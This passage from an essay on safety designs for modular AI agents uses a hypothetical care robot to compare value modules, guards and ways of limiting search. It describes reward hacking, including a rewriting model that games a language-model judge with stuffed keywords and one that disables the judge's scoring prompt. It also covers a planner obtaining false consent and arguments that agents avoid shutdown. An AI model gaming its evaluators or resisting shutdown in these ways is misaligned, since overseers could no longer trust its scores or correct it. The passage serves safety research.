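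*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) is a position paper that proposes an agent with six modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, and a world model predicts future states. A cost module rates each state with one number, which LeCun calls the agent's discomfort, and an actor searches for actions that keep this number low. A short-term memory stores past states with their costs, and a configurator prepares the other modules for the current task.

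The actor considers a sequence of *T* actions, and the world model predicts the state after each one. The actor then looks for the sequence with the lowest total cost:

$$s_{t+1} = \mathrm{Pred}(s_t, a_t), \qquad (a_0^*,\dots,a_{T-1}^*) = \arg\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t)$$

The agent carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again. The cost of a state has two parts:

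$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, \mathrm{IC}_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, \mathrm{TC}_j(s)$$

The intrinsic costs IC are hard-wired. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints as examples. The trainable costs TC make up the critic, which learns from the stored episodes to predict future intrinsic costs.

The critic matters most when harm arrives after the planner's horizon. Suppose the care robot plans one hour ahead, a patient refuses a heart drug, and any harm would appear tomorrow. With invented costs, the robot might compare its options like this:

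| Action | Intrinsic cost within the hour | Critic's forecast of later cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Remind in an hour | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Notify the doctor | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The robot chooses the reminder. If its critic had trained only on patients who came to no harm, the critic's forecasts might all be close to zero, and the robot would accept the refusal. The hard-wired costs are the same in both cases, so a family that read only those costs could not predict what the robot would do.

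The influence of the hard-wired costs can also vary, because in LeCun's formula the configurator sets the weights *u* and *v* so that the agent can concentrate on different subgoals at different times. If it lowered the weight on "do not override a refusal" to almost zero, the constraint would remain in the code but have almost no effect. An auditor would therefore need a log of the weights for every decision. According to Meta AI, the gradient of the cost can also flow back through the other modules for learning as well as planning. This is how joint training can mix values into a world model.

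*Yann LeCun A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a discussion post on the forum LessWrong, raises the more basic objection that simple cost functions, such as one on human pain, would lead a sufficiently advanced system to catastrophe. It argues that the written function would not capture what people meant by it, and that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. On the ward, a robot that minimized only pain would have a reason to keep patients sedated.

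LeCun's design comes closest to answering this objection by allowing the intrinsic cost to include behavioural constraints that training cannot alter. This keeps a good cost from drifting, but it doesn't ensure that the cost is good to begin with, and it makes a bad cost harder to correct.

LeCun and his collaborators have so far built mostly the world model. They use a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract representation of what comes next and leaves out unpredictable details. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, used such a model to plan short movements of a robot arm by searching for actions whose predicted result came closest to a picture of the goal. That picture took the place of the whole cost module. VL-JEPA followed in December 2025. According to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*, this model of 1.6 billion weights matches the best 2-billion-weight models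 at understanding images, with 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. This result concerns perception, not whether a cost module can hold values.

Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs because he considers language models a dead end. The company raised $1.03 billion before it had a product or a research result of its own. In September 2026 its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said it was in a "research and building phase" (ClawBeat, *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets*, 2026).

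### A certificate before the policy runs

LeCun's actor always wants a lower cost. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, would instead have a system show that it is safe enough before anyone uses it. Their family of designs has three components: a world model, a safety specification that describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee. One form of that guarantee covers a whole set of world models $\mathcal{M}$, because nobody knows which one is right:

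$$\pi \text{ is certified} \iff P_M(\pi \text{ violates } \varphi) \le \delta \ \text{ for every } M \in \mathcal{M}$$

Here φ is the specification and δ is the highest acceptable risk. An agent that maximizes a score solves a different problem:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[R]$$

Suppose the specification says that when a patient refuses a life-saving drug, the robot may fail to tell a nurse in at most one case in 10,000. A policy that fails once in 20,000 cases passes, and failing only once in a million earns no extra credit. If the robot were instead scored on how rarely it failed, it would always gain a little by calling a nurse more often, and might end up calling about every vitamin pill. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a specification can be satisfied completely, because this relieves the pressure to optimize, so they exclude measures with no upper limit.

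The certificate only shows whether a policy meets the specification, though. The task normally determines which of the passing policies is used, and a strong planner may then find one that meets the wording of the specification but defeats its purpose.

A specification can also refer to things that a reward function usually can't, such as what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. Shields apply a similar approach on a smaller scale, but Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a world model that covers every future effect relevant to the specification.

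"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades each component by how much safety it would provide. The options for a world model range from having none, through an opaque trained simulator, to a model verified against the laws of physics. Verifiers run from level 0, with no guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. Ordinary testing reaches only the lower levels. Strong guarantees need level 8 or higher, where the verifier can at least report how much it has left unchecked. Finding a proof is hard, but a few hundred lines of code can check one, so users wouldn't have to trust the AI that found it.

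Many specifications for a ward would probably fall in the middle of the scale, where people write the rule in logic and a neural network determines when its terms apply. A proof that the robot never overrides a refusal would then cover only the cases that the network classifies as refusals.

Critics of the approach doubt that anyone can model the world accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can take the model's uncertainty into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a policy proven safe in the model is safe in reality with probability of at least

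$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

This makes the assumption explicit but also shows how demanding it is. A robot that makes one decision a minute makes 1,440 a day. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the guarantee for a full day is only 24%. Reaching 99.86% requires an error rate of about one in a million.

Their second reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity must operate in a world predictable enough to model. That seems right, but the dangerous system's own model could be unreadable to people, and an auditor needs a readable one. They also point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that in theirs the assumptions are written down. They doubt anyone can model human behaviour both readably and accurately, so they suggest listing possible behaviours and verifying the policy against each. The robot would then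 have to be safe whether the patient swallows the pill, spits it out or hides it, which may leave it with few useful actions.

Writing the specification may be the harder problem. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should do, and that AI could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them disagree. Their approach therefore shares this difficulty with others, but they have not removed it. Their example specification for a household robot lists cleaning, fetching and "ensuring no harm comes to humans", all in plain English. Elsewhere they call harm a vague term with controversial edge cases, and a refused dose is one of those cases.

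Dalrymple and colleagues cite narrower working examples. Engineers already write formal specifications for aircraft controllers and robots that must avoid collisions, and researchers have used AI to translate simple programs between languages with a proof that the two versions are equivalent. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend starting with similar tasks, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. In each case, people can state the unacceptable result in physical or digital terms. The British research agency ARIA, where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, has funded a programme on the same three components.

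### A judge of harm with no goals of its own

Dalrymple's co-author Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has also proposed a design that asks less of mathematics and more of a trained predictor. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call it Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories that explain the data, and its inference machine uses them to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. It is not meant to want anything. When a separate agent proposes an action, Scientist AI serves as the guard:

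1. It works out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule written in words.
2. It estimates the probability that the action violates at least one of them.
3. If that probability exceeds a threshold τ, the system rejects the action.

$$\text{reject } a \iff P(\text{violation} \mid a, x) > \tau$$

People can read and change both the rule and the threshold, but a rule such as "do not harm the patient" can be interpreted in more than one way. Overriding a refusal is a harm under one interpretation, and going without a heart drug is a harm under another. The second step counts a violation under either interpretation, so the guard might reject both calling the doctor and accepting the refusal. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the guard could then point to the safest option or refer the case to people.

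The predictor would not settle which interpretation is right. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, say that it is not guaranteed to reach the moral truth. Its training data would record moral claims as things people said, so it might predict that most nurses would object to the call, or that the patient would be angry. The predictor would not determine how much that anger should count, so a hospital with a Scientist AI would still need the value module and its priorities.

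The 2026 paper also changes the test. The guard compares the probability of harm if the system goes ahead, $p_a$, with the probability if it abstains, $p_0$:

$$\log\frac{p_a}{1-p_a} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha$$

This comparison helps when doing nothing is dangerous. If staying silent carries a 20% risk of harm and sending a reminder carries a 10% risk, a fixed limit of 5% would block the reminder, but the comparison allows it. However, the formula responds to relative changes in risk. An action that raises a risk from one in a million to one in 100,000 scores 2.3, while one that raises it from 10% to 40% scores 1.8. With α at 2, the guard would block the first action and allow the second, so a hospital would also want an absolute limit.

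### Whether the predictor would stay free of goals

A system that only answers questions still affects the world, because people act on its answers. Bengio and colleagues concede that a predictor that cared about its long-run accuracy would have a reason to make the world more predictable. Their 2025 paper has several defences:

- Training uses a fixed dataset and changes only the system's own parameters, so the real-world effects of an answer never earn it anything.
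- Each consistent question has one correct probability given the data, which leaves no equally good answers to choose between.
- A question can stipulate that nobody will act on the answer, which rules out self-fulfilling predictions.
- The system keeps no memory from one question to the next.
- A theory with a hidden agenda takes longer to write down. Ten extra bits of description make it 1,024 times less probable at the outset.

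The last of these looks the weakest. It penalizes goals hidden in a theory, but a neural network has to do the estimating, and a goal could also arise in the network's weights. The 2026 paper acknowledges this possibility and tries to bound the risk:

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

The proof sorts all possible predictors into bands by how far their probabilities are from the correct ones. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training made such predictors up to a thousand times more common, the risk would be at most one in a million.

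The accuracy bands are necessary because training finds accurate predictors even though they are also extremely rare among random networks. The argument therefore requires dangerous predictors to be rare among equally accurate ones. The inequality is almost trivial, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the two numbers. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small but do not measure them.

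They expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be small because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate risk in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training rewards that. This argument is persuasive for a plot that takes months but much less relevant to the refused heart drug, where one underestimate could kill the patient and the paper's guarantee explicitly excludes honest mistakes.

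Training also has to keep the predictor from picking up human drives from human text. Bengio and colleagues would rewrite each source so that "the patient's son wrote that the pills are poison" is recorded as a fact and "the pills are poison" is a separate hypothesis with its own probability. Training a model only to continue text does not require it to separate the two. Bengio and colleagues describe what the rewriting must achieve but have no finished algorithm for it. They also acknowledge that the network might hold beliefs it cannot put into words.

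The guarantee doesn't extend to an agent built around the predictor. Separate, auditable code would query the predictor and take the actions, and the agent as a whole would still have goals. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one layer among others, combined with independent verification and operational controls. Bengio has said that Scientist AI, when used as a guard, must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*.

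Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build the system. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes LawZero's immediate goal as a guardrail that developers could attach to existing models, which matches the plan in the 2025 paper to start by adapting language models. In July 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said it needed to train and evaluate core components at scale. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the Canadian and German governments have since given LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*.

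In its announcement of the 2026 paper, LawZero concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This goes further than the theorem, which covers only harm from goals that arise inside the predictor. A guard that withholds every risky answer will also withhold some useful ones, and testing is the only way to find out how many.

### Byrnes's fixed teacher and free learner

Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, asks what would happen if developers built an AI on the same principles as the brain. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* he divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns from scratch during a lifetime, and a steering subsystem, which does not. The learning subsystem is over 90% of the brain and includes the cortex. The steering subsystem is basically the hypothalamus and brainstem. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the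 steering subsystem as mostly hard-wired, and as the source of the goals and reward signals that shape what the rest of the brain learns, such as that pain is bad and eating when hungry is good.

Byrnes thinks the brain runs a yet-to-be-invented variation on model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent plans with a learned world model. The simplest textbook version of learning from reward gives the flavour of it:

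$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,\delta_t$$

The steering subsystem supplies the reward *r*. *V* is the learning subsystem's estimate of how good a situation is, γ discounts the future, and δ measures how much better or worse things went than expected. The learning rate η sets how much each δ changes *V*.

Suppose a care robot's fixed circuit sends −1 whenever a patient pushes its arm away. At first the robot predicts nothing bad when a patient turns her head, so *V* is 0. With a learning rate of one half and no later consequences, one push after a head turn lowers *V* to −0.5, and a second lowers it to −0.75. The robot soon begins to hold back when it sees a head turn, though no one programmed it to. But it may have learned only to avoid being pushed, not to respect refusals, in which case it might ignore the refusals of a patient too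 weak to push.

LeCun's intrinsic cost and critic have much the same roles as *r* and *V*. In both designs, a fixed circuit can respond to a push but can't contain the concept of respecting a refusal, because that concept forms only in the learning subsystem, in a place nobody can specify beforehand. One suggested shortcut is to start with a trained model that already has the concept and have the steering subsystem point to it. Someone would still have to find the concept in the model and check that the pointer works after further learning.

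Byrnes calls the safe use of such a system an open technical problem, and his book ends with a list of open questions.

His account also makes the robot harder to audit and correct. He sees no deep distinction in the brain's algorithms between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means. An auditor who found that the robot valued accepting refusals could not tell from this whether it cared about the patient's choice or expected a reward to follow. If a hospital changed the circuit to reward accepting refusals, the robot's old estimates would persist until it had met enough refusals to revise them, whereas a new rule in GRACE's Moral Module would apply to the next patient.

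No one has yet invented the algorithm, so the brain is the only working example of the full design. People have broadly similar reward circuits but still disagree about whether a nurse may override a patient's refusal, which suggests that an auditor could learn only a limited amount from reading those circuits.

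## What happens when a planner searches against the value module

A planner that keeps whichever plan the value module rates highest, as LeCun's does, also selects for the module's mistakes. Suppose the care robot considers many ways to offer a patient her heart drug, and its value module counts any "yes" as consent. In most plans, the robot asks her whether she wants the pill. In one, it asks, "Shall I stop asking you about this?" and gives her the pill when she says yes. The module rates that plan highly on autonomy. A robot that compared three plans would probably never find it, but one that compared thousands might, and would then choose it.

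Overoptimization means searching so hard for a high score from an imperfect evaluator that true quality lags behind the score or falls. A modular agent's planner can query an evaluator thousands of times before each action. A monolithic policy has no separate evaluator to search against while it runs, although its training may have used one.

### Why the winning plan is overrated

Let a plan's score *S* be its true value *V* plus an independent error *E*, and let both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Value and error then contribute equally to the differences between scores, so on average half of any high score is error:

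$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}\,S = \frac{S}{2}$$

| Plans compared | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | True value if 1 plan in 1,000 gets 10 undeserved points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.97 |

In the third column, the best-rated of 1,000 plans has about twice the true value of the best-rated of 10. But the amount by which the score overstates the true value also roughly doubles, from 1.09 to 2.29. With a perfect evaluator, the planner would have chosen a plan with a true value of 3.24 from the same 1,000.

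The last column adds a rare, large error. Ten plans have a 1% chance of including one that gets the undeserved points, while 1,000 plans have a 63% chance. The planner nearly always picks such a plan, and if there is only one, its true value is on average no better than a random plan's. Searching through 1,000 plans therefore gives a worse result than searching through 10. The drop would be larger if the overrated plans were also harmful, as the trick question is.

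Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version for models trained on a learned reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If large errors in the reward are rare enough (light-tailed), relaxing the penalty lets true value rise without limit. If large errors are more common (heavy-tailed), some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, but they warn that future ones may not be, because heavy-tailed distributions are common in real applications.

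### A robot that planned its way to failure

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured the effect in simulated robots. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimize for it. Their planner starts from a cloned policy, a network trained to imitate recorded behaviour. At each time step the planner:

1. makes 256 noisy variations of the cloned policy's plan for the next 20 steps;
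2. simulates each variation and adds up the ratings from a learned scorer;
3. weights each plan by $\exp(\text{score}/\lambda)$, averages the plans and carries out the first action of the average.

The temperature λ sets how hard the planner searches, much as β does in reward-guided text generation. Gentle search (λ = 3) spreads the weight over many plans, while hard search (λ = 0.01) puts nearly all of it on the top-rated ones. The scorer is a small network trained with the Bradley-Terry formula on choices that people or a program made between pairs of recorded movements. In the main tests, the planner used the true simulator as its world model, so bad plans could not be due to wrong predictions.

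The table gives the true return, which the scorer was supposed to estimate. The cheetah and the hopper are simulated walkers. In the other tasks a robot arm opens a drawer or slides a plate.

| Task and labelled pairs | Cloned policy alone | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
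| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

Harder search lowered the true return on every main task except opening a window, where it raised the return from 295 to at least 375. The scorer doesn't fully explain the hopper's lower return, because hard search hurt there even with a perfect scorer. The planner looks only 20 steps ahead, so it misses falls that happen later. For the arm, the scorer was clearly the cause of the lower returns. With human labels and hard search, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, although the cloned policy opened it every time without the value module and planner.

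Increasing the number of synthetic labels to 2,000 made hard search safe on the drawer (948, against 899 for gentle search) but not on the plate (319, against 977).

### Why tests of the scorer gave no warning

The scorer trained on human labels had the best test result, agreeing with 97% of held-out human choices, but it was the worst one to plan with. Bakshi and Bose trace this to 55 of the 300 pairs, in which the person labelling them could not tell the two options apart. Hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when they ordered all 300 pairs by true return, but never when they left out those 55 and ordered the rest the same way.

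A planner that compares variations of one plan depends on the value module to rank options that differ only slightly. But a module could agree with nurses on every clear case and still have learned almost nothing about the difference between a gentle reminder and a slightly firmer one.

The drawer scorer with 500 synthetic labels chose correctly in 88% of held-out pairs. On the planner's own proposals, its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with true return, so it ordered roughly 52% of pairs correctly. The hopper scorer showed the reverse pattern, with a correlation of 0.08 on the recorded data but 0.66 on the planner's proposals.

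Testing the value module in isolation can measure it on plans unlike the ones the planner proposes. An auditor has to run the planner, collect its plans and have people rank them. The result applies only to that planner at that strength of search. If a hospital installs a planner that compares ten times as many plans, it has to test the value module again, even though the module hasn't changed. This weakens one of the main attractions of a modular design, that engineers can replace one part without re-examining the others.

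Reading the logged scores catches only some failures. On the drawer task with synthetic labels, the scorer's estimate rose sharply while the true return fell, as the arm moved into a corner that the training data never covered. With human labels, the estimate fell too, and the arm pulled at the air about 10 cm short of the handle. Someone reading the log would see the second failure, but the first would look like a success.

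The effect persisted when Bakshi and Bose replaced the true simulator with a learned world model, and when the scorer judged camera images. But their tasks are all simulated, the networks are small, most results are averages of 10 runs, and the two researchers labelled the drawer pairs themselves. The experiments show that good test results can coexist with severe overoptimization, but they don't show how often this happens in larger systems.

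### Language models as evaluators

Searching against a language model's judgement can fail in the same way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems in which one language model rewrites another's instructions and keeps the versions that a language-model judge scores higher. In one case, the judge checked whether explanations of problems in contracts matched those of human reviewers. It gave higher scores to explanations containing certain keywords, and the rewriting model exploited this by having every explanation begin with a stock passage full of them. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying real defects.

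In another case, the rewriting model replaced the judge's scoring instructions with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any ratings, and the surrounding software silently filled in every rating as 3 out of 5. These default scores happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the software accepted the change. The search had exploited an error-handling rule at the interface, which an examination of the judge alone would have missed. Wahi's report covers one developer's systems and test sets of 9 to 100 cases, so it documents the failures but doesn't show how common they are.

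Choosing the best of a few candidates can bring little improvement even when nothing exploits the judge. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), a judge picked the best of four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated moderately (0.47) with the reference labels, but its choices captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over random choice. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, and among answers to the same prompt it was only 0.27. The judge's scores were also so coarse that they tied in 67% of comparisons.

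A value module could similarly distinguish easy patients from difficult ones without identifying the best plan for any of them. Asking it to compare plans directly may help. Landesberg's judge captured 21.1% of the possible improvement when it scored answers separately and 61.2% when it compared two side by side.

### Turner's argument against optimizing for ratings

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that nobody should build an agent whose aim is to find plans that an evaluator rates highly. He compared two children. One wants to work hard and behave well, while the other wants to do whatever his mother would judge to be working hard and behaving well. At first they act alike. As the second child gets cleverer, he finds mistakes in his mother's judgement and has reason to exploit them, because he cares only about her evaluation. The first child has no reason to look for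 those mistakes.

Turner argues that an agent searching a large enough space of plans will find inputs that the evaluator overrates, even if the evaluator is a fixed mathematical function and the agent never tampers with it. He thinks making the evaluator smarter doesn't help much if the planner also gets smarter and knows how it is graded. He was about 95% confident that people will not train an evaluator secure against a planner of comparable intelligence. Even if they could, he considers it wasteful to build one part that tries to fool another.

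He accepts that an agent may rate plans. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun is not searching for flaws in their own sense of fun. He objects to making the rating itself the goal and to treating a search over all possible plans as the ideal.

The main reply is that the alternative design can also end up with the wrong values. To produce an agent that cares about a patient's choice, developers would probably train it on rewards or examples, and training selects whatever behaviour scores well. If the trainers mistake a confused "yes" for consent and reward it, the agent may come to value getting a "yes" and pursue that with all its ability. Turner answers that values can be imperfect without being disastrous, because an agent that roughly cares about the right thing does not go looking for errors in its own values. His critics respond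 that an agent with the wrong value is already optimizing for an error, so it doesn't need to look for one.

Experiments on robots trained without a run-time planner give the reply some support. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with rewards from Robometer, a model that rates robots from camera images. The policy's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of success instead raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged. On a physical robot, training with Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials.

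Robometer had looked accurate because it scored a success above a failure 85% of the time. In most of the failures, though, the robot barely moved anything, so they were easy to recognize. Robometer scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. Training made both successes and wrong-drawer failures more common because both scored well above the failures they replaced. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems finding unexpected solutions, including many in which a system exploited a badly specified reward during training.

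These cases show that a monolithic design does not avoid overoptimization, but they don't settle what a much more capable agent would care about, which is Turner's main concern. For present systems, the important difference between the designs is when exploitation happens. A monolithic policy learns its exploits during training, so testers have a chance to count them before anyone uses it, whereas a modular robot's planner can find a new one at any time while the robot is working on the ward. But the hospital can correct the modular robot's evaluator or restrict its search immediately, without retraining the whole agent.

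### Averages of evaluators and their shared errors

An obvious remedy is to average several evaluators, so that a plan has to fool more than one. If *J* evaluators each have error variance σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the error of their average has variance

$$v = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

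$J_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent evaluators that would do as well as the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found that four learned judges did only as well as about 1.5 independent ones. The formula then gives a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would do only as well as 1.8 independent ones.

They also bound how much search can exploit the average. For errors with light tails, the expected overstatement of the best of *K* candidates is at most

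$$\bar b + \sqrt{2v\log K}$$

where $\bar b$ is any error that applies equally to every candidate and so doesn't affect the choice. Four independent judges would halve the second term, whereas four judges worth 1.5 reduce it by only 18%.

Disagreement among the judges doesn't reveal errors they all share. If every judge overrates a plan by the same amount, their scores match the ones they would give a plan that was better by that amount. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish the two cases. Five value modules that count any "yes" as consent would all approve the trick question, so catching the error requires outside evidence, such as a nurse's review of what the patient understood.

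In a test on school mathematics, judges chose among 32 answers from a small language model. A perfect judge would have picked a correct answer for 36.7% of the problems, and five judges averaged together did so for 10.0%. Across all numbers of candidate answers, using five judges instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points and clearly reduced the overstatement. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the judges reliably beat the plain average.

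Different kinds of evaluator may not make independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with classifier-like models that return only probabilities, and found that the two kinds mostly made the same mistakes. Passing one model's uncertain cases to another gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

### Pessimistic scores

A planner can also penalize plans on which the evaluators disagree. If $\bar r(a)$ is their average score for plan *a* and $\mathrm{sd}(a)$ the standard deviation of their scores, the pessimistic score is

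$$r_{\text{pess}}(a) = \bar r(a) - k\,\mathrm{sd}(a)$$

A larger *k* makes the planner more cautious. Bakshi and Bose tried this with five scorers and *k* = 1. On the drawer task with synthetic labels, the arm had been moving into unfamiliar positions where the scorers disagreed, and the penalty raised the return under hard search from 504 to 801. With human labels, the scorers made the same mistakes, and the drawer opened in only 1 of 10 runs. Across the tasks, disagreement understated the actual spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

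### Quantilizers

A quantilizer does not choose the plan with the highest score. It starts with a trusted distribution of plans, such as the ways nurses normally respond to a refusal, takes the top fraction *q* by score, and picks from those at random. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal definition. If *P*(*a*) is the probability of plan *a* in the trusted distribution, then, leaving ties aside, the quantilizer chooses it with probability

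$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} P(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a planner picks at random from the top fraction *q* of plans, no plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was before the selection. If nurses do something seriously wrong in one case in 10,000, a robot that picks at random from the top tenth of their responses does so in at most one case in 1,000, however much its value module overrates that mistake.

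This protection disappears as *q* shrinks. In the earlier example, where one plan in 1,000 gets 10 undeserved points, choosing from the top 10% gives an average true value of 1.23, and choosing from the top 1% gives 1.7. In the top 0.1%, almost every plan is overrated, and the average true value drops to about zero. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that stricter selection can seem to improve performance in this way until it fails, possibly suddenly.

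*Embedded Agency* also raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how to choose the acceptable risk. On a ward, records of nurses' responses are a natural starting point for the distribution, but the robot would then rarely do anything much better than a good nurse. A quantilizer also has no special reason to preserve its restraint if it modifies itself or builds another agent.

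*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) derives a similar guarantee for an agent that sometimes observes the wrong reward. The agent chooses at random among policies that lead to high observed reward, which spreads its time over many states. If *n* states support an observed reward of at least δ, and *k* of them are corrupt and really worth nothing, the long-run average true reward is at least

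$$\delta\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)$$

With δ = 0.9 and 10 corrupt states out of 1,000, this is 0.891. An agent that sought only the highest reward might spend all its time in a corrupt state and earn nothing. The guarantee is useless if most of the high-reward states are corrupt.

### Limits on how hard the planner searches

Bakshi and Bose derive how much search an imperfect scorer can support. Suppose the planner spreads its weight evenly over the best *k* of *N* plans. If the scorer's errors have standard deviation σ across those *N* plans, the true gain over not searching is at least

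$$\text{apparent gain} - \sigma\sqrt{\frac{N}{k}-1}$$

Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and σ is 0.2. The best of 256 plans typically scores 2.8 above average, but the worst-case loss is 3.2, so the planner can't guarantee any gain. If it averages over the best 64 plans, the apparent gain falls to 1.27 and the worst-case loss to 0.35, which guarantees a gain of about 0.9. In the experiments, hard search often gained more on average than the cautious rule, but at its worst moment it lost between 1.6 and 8 standard deviations. A robot that plans at every step has many chances to incur such a loss.

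To use the rule, someone has to estimate σ. Bakshi and Bose ranked 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals by true return and counted the share *c* that the scorer ordered the same way. They converted this share into an estimated correlation:

$$\hat\rho = \sin\!\big(\pi(c-\tfrac12)\big)$$

The planner searches less intensively when the correlation is low, and stops searching when it is zero or negative. The table compares this calibrated search with the pessimistic score by the fraction of runs that succeeded.

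| Controller | Drawer, synthetic labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate, synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
| Hard search | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
| Pessimistic score, hard search | 801 (10/10) | 261 (1/10) | 406 (8/10) |
| Calibrated search | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |

Calibrated search was the safest remedy, but on these tasks it did slightly worse than the cloned policy without a planner. It prevented damage mainly because it stopped the planner from searching. It also relied on true rankings that a deployed robot would not have. When one researcher ranked the pairs for a scorer trained on their own labels, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it opened in all 10. A hospital should therefore not ask the nurses who trained the value module to calibrate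 it.

Alternatively, the planner can pursue its task while the value module only rejects plans. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is less likely to exploit a helper model if its goal is largely independent of the helper's output. But if the planner can keep trying, it may still find a bad plan that the guard passes. If the guard wrongly passes 1% of bad plans and the planner offers 50 different bad ones, at least one gets through about 39% of the time. GRACE's Guard can request another proposal after a veto, so its designers would need to limit the number of attempts and have the system refer the case to a nurse when the limit is reached.

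Of the remedies Bakshi and Bose tested, labelling the planner's own behaviour helped most. When they used half of the drawer's 500 labels on recordings of the planner at work, hard search scored 834 instead of 504. Adding the pessimistic score raised this to 975, better than the cloned policy alone. On the ward, nurses would have to judge plans that no nurse would have proposed, such as asking a patient whether to stop asking, and a new planner would produce new ones for them to judge.

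## Verifying and testing the parts of a modular agent

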